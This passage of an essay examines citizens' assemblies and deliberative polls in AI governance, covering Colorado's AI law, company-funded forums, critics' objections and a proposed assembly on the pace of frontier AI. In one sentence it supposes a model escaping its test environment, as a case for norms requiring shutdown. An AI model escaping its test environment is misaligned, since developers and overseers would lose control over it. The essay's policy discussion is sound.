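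The law was a good subject for deliberation because it was real, legislators were still debating it, and much of the debate was about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. But the Colorado sample had only 52 people. If half of 52 randomly chosen people support a proposal, the true figure for informed residents could easily be from 36% to 64%. A sample that small could show a legislator that a proposal was very popular, but not which side had the majority on a close question. For the 202 national participants, the margin is about 7 points either way.

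Colorado's legislators did not have to respond to the poll, and organised groups kept shaping the law. xAI sued in April 2026. On 14 May, SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the old law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, "hard-fought" and narrower than its predecessor.

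The new law still does a lot for people who don't know that a program is judging them. According to 商傳媒's summary, a company must tell people before it uses such a program in an important decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the program's role. They can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision.

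But individuals cannot sue under the law; only the state attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies will have 60 days to fix a violation unless it is deliberate or repeated. In Birkeland (2026), *AI policy group makes recommendations*, Rodriguez said that his core values were letting consumers know about a decision and giving them a chance to correct it, and that he wanted the law to have teeth. The law provides for the first two, but how strongly it is enforced depends on the attorney general and a court. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit.

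The law covers programs that "materially influence" a decision. That autumn, the attorney general's office had not yet settled what that means and asked for comments on a low and a high threshold. Most Coloradans will never hear of this choice, though it will determine which of them receive a notice.

If companies comply, the notices could improve public understanding more than any briefing. A job applicant cannot have an informed view of screening programs if she doesn't know that one has rejected her.

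### Who pays, and who has to act

AI companies have paid for several of the largest forums. In 2022, Meta ran one on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It later ran two on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab analysed one of these in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The lab's *AI Wearables* describes another forum it worked on with Meta, about devices such as smart glasses, with 550 participants in the United States and India.

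Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that deliberation tends to make people more optimistic about AI, which is a convenient finding for a company that sells AI. Company funding probably doesn't explain the finding, though, since the Norwegian experiment had a similar result and was publicly funded by the Research Council of Norway. The sponsor's choice of questions is a bigger concern. Meta's forums covered chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and how long to keep data, but a company is less likely to pay a thousand people to discuss whether it should release the product.

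Companies can also stop seeking public input whenever they like. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles that an AI model should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on those principles. In some areas it was less biased than the company's standard model. But a small internal team, with help from a few outside experts, wrote the new principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore, a political theorist who advised that programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach would have allowed.

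Governments are not necessarily better. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without a filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The essay in favour of government by lot says more than 60% of the proposals are now policy, but that figure depends on whether weakened proposals count, and critics treat the convention as a failure. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning that such projects can produce a lot of activity but little influence unless an institution commits to using the results, based on online participation under President Obama and in Singapore.

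### What citizens can tell officials

Even so, citizens know some things that specialists do not. Sam Altman recently argued that AI's benefits justify putting up with "some bad things happening", as Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. An engineer may be able to estimate how many bad things will happen, but how many are acceptable depends on people's values, and Altman has no special expertise in what other people value. Citizens may also know about local harms, such as hospital staff ignoring an alarm system because it goes off all day.

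The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is the best-known critic of the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. One of the five objections in his *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) is that this participation is redundant. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* cites him for the view that existing legislatures, agencies and courts should make these decisions. If a legislature is bad at learning what voters want, it seems better to improve it than to create another institution alongside it.

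He is right that a new institution should have to justify its cost. But American state politicians have misjudged their own voters by as much as 36 points, and ordinary polls cannot correct such errors on a question that voters have never thought about. A deliberative poll is also a modest addition, since it makes no decisions and can report to the existing legislature. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* also replies that democratic institutions are themselves influenced by AI, so they may not be able to control it from outside.

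The argument about local harms has a statistical problem. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejected 2% of adults last year. An assembly of 50 people chosen at random would include one of them on average, but the chance that it would include none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Random selection is a good way to learn what most people value, but it can easily miss people with an unusual experience. An organiser who wants to hear about rare harms has to find the people who suffered them and invite them as witnesses.

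### Whether input makes rules legitimate

Another argument is that people have more reason to accept a rule if they, or people like them, helped make it. Himmelreich replies that the call to democratise AI does not answer any real demand for legitimation. This reply is persuasive for many decisions about products. A company that makes its chatbot less chatty does not have to let users vote on the change, and those who dislike it can leave. The reply is much less persuasive for laws, which people must obey, and for systems they cannot avoid, such as a program that helps decide whether they get parole.

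*Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* identifies eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. It still accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

The harder problem is that almost everyone is outside the assembly. If 150 French citizens study a law and approve of it, almost 70 million others have not done so. Those others did not elect the 150 and cannot vote them out. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests publicising the participants' reasons so that others can judge whether they are convincing. This would help, but people who read the reasons and disagree would still have no say.

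It therefore makes more sense to have an elected body decide after hearing from the assembly. Cambridge did this in 1977, when a board of residents advised the city council and the council voted. Ireland went further by putting the decision to the whole electorate, which voted in 2018 to end the constitutional ban on abortion, as a citizens' assembly had recommended. In both cases the people who had deliberated gave advice, and the decision's legitimacy came from voters.

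### Whether lotteries can balance lobbying

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, so they don't need campaign donations and won't stand for re-election, which leaves super PACs nothing to threaten them with. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, makes this case in Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies*. This may be the most attractive argument for assemblies, given how much AI companies and investors spent on the 2026 midterms.

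Some political scientists who study how people organise think supporters of "mini-publics" (groups of citizens chosen by lot, such as citizens' assemblies) misunderstand politics. In their view, these supporters hope to replace the struggle for power with calm reasoning, but that struggle continues outside the assembly however reasonable its members are. Unions, churches, parties and campaign groups last for years, so they can strike bargains, remember promises and punish politicians who break them. Members of an assembly go home after the last weekend, which leaves nobody to fight for their report if the government ignores it.

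The development of the US algorithm for allocating donated kidneys is an example of public input into a technical policy. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. These groups kept meeting even though they wanted different things, and after about ten years they reached a rough compromise that most of them could accept.

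Colorado's experience supports this objection. The compromise of August 2025 failed because one organised side withdrew, and it's hard to see how a deliberative poll could have held that side to the deal. Companies can also still lobby when participants are chosen by lottery. They can press for sympathetic experts and a favourable briefing beforehand, then lobby the legislators who receive the recommendations.

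But lasting organisations don't represent everyone. Rejected job applicants, for example, have no equivalent of a patients' association, as Olson's theory predicts. An assembly chosen by lottery can represent interests that have no lobby, and campaign groups can then cite its findings. A consumer group that could tell legislators what informed Coloradans wanted, with figures from a proper sample, would at least be harder to dismiss as a special interest. So an assembly seems most useful as a supplement to organised politics and would probably fail as a substitute for it.

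### Designing for the objections

Good design can meet some of these objections almost completely, and others hardly at all.

| Objection | Design feature | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever writes the briefing controls the result | Opposing sides approve the text; participants choose questions for experts | Both sides may share a blind spot |
| The sponsor picks convenient questions | Public funding and an independent agenda | Governments have convenient questions too |
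| Few members have suffered rare harms | Testimony from people who have | Someone chooses the witnesses |
| Deliberation is too slow | Short polls, or a standing panel | Emergencies |
| Officials ignore the advice | A duty to reply in public by a fixed date, or a referendum | The reply can be "no" |
| Members have no lasting power | Campaign groups help set the agenda and follow up | Groups have interests of their own |

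The briefing deserves the most care. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, from fAIrgov, reports another Norwegian survey, in which public administrators were the most optimistic about AI in public services and ordinary citizens were the most sceptical. Administrators also considered themselves the best informed. An organiser who asks them to explain AI to the public will get knowledgeable speakers, but quite possibly also a result more favourable to AI.

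Researchers could measure this effect by giving each half of the sample a different briefing. Supporters of a law would write one and opponents would check it, and the roles would be reversed for the other. If support ended at 70% in one half and 66% in the other, the choice of briefing would not matter much. If it ended at 70% and 45%, officials should not claim to know what informed citizens want. The test would cost little more than an ordinary deliberative poll, though it would need a larger sample than Colorado's 52.

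The slowness of citizens' assemblies matters less if citizens answer the right questions. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are suited to setting norms in advance and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. They are not suited to choosing a response to an emergency, or to working out why an AI system failed, which takes specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. For example, an assembly could decide in advance that a developer must shut down a model that escapes its test environment, but nobody should convene one during an incident to decide whether a model has escaped.

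A duty to reply is the least demanding remedy for governments ignoring public advice. Under such a duty, Colorado's legislators could have kept their law unchanged, but they would have had to explain publicly where they disagreed with informed residents. Journalists and campaign groups could then have used that explanation to question their decisions.

### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent proposal, that citizens help decide how fast companies develop the most capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, doubt that the executives' agreement will be enough, because American and Chinese leaders each fear that slowing down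 would give the other country the lead.

They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and chases a hare only if he expects the others to do the same.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is the better choice when

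4*p* > 3,

or when *p* is above 75%. Nobody has to force either country. They need only enough confidence in each other, and for that Landemore and Tang want two things: outside evaluators who can verify what the companies are doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies hire, and who use the companies' own risk thresholds, would not reassure a rival government. So they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

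The reasoning depends on the claim that neither country would rather race than have both slow down. If racing while the other country slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and a trustworthy witness would change nothing. President Trump seems to see it this way. He rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix (2026) quotes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Landemore and Tang would answer that an unsafe race could ruin the winner too. They may be right, but then the disagreement is about how dangerous the race is, and leaders who doubt the danger have little reason to defer to an assembly about it.

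In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A global assembly might not agree with them. If it reflected the world's population, about four of every 100 members would be American and about 35 Chinese or Indian. Landemore herself expects people in India and Africa to put more weight on development than Westerners do. American senators might not take instructions from the assembly even if it agreed with their voters, and Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. It is also unclear why laypeople would be more credible than, say, a joint team of American and Chinese engineers on whether a company is keeping its promises. Laypeople would have a better claim to judge how much risk is worth taking.

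Weeks earlier, Landemore had proposed a faster process in which AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global one. She concedes that the chatbots are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person. People who think AI is risky are also less willing to join a discussion run by an AI system, so the method could lose many of the people a debate about risk most needs. The resulting "constitution" would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but find it embarrassing to do so.

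Taiwan has successfully consulted the public on a smaller scale. According to Participedia, its digital ministry commissioned "alignment assemblies" on generative AI, which combined public sessions with Polis, an online tool for finding statements that people with different views can accept. In 2024, by Tang's account, the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. In March, 447 of them discussed the problem online in small groups. They wanted platforms that had not checked an advertiser's identity to share liability for that advertiser's fraud, and in July parliament passed a law along these lines.

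The process went from discussion to law in four months, which is a good answer to the complaint that deliberation takes too long. But the method may not work as well on harder subjects. Hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements, and the companies that would pay for the new rules were mostly foreign. Tang was also the minister in charge, which calls for some caution about the account and made the government more likely to listen. Taiwan's government had asked for the advice, had the power to follow it and was already looking for a way to act. An assembly on the pace of frontier AI would be advising the US and Chinese governments, which have not asked for its advice.
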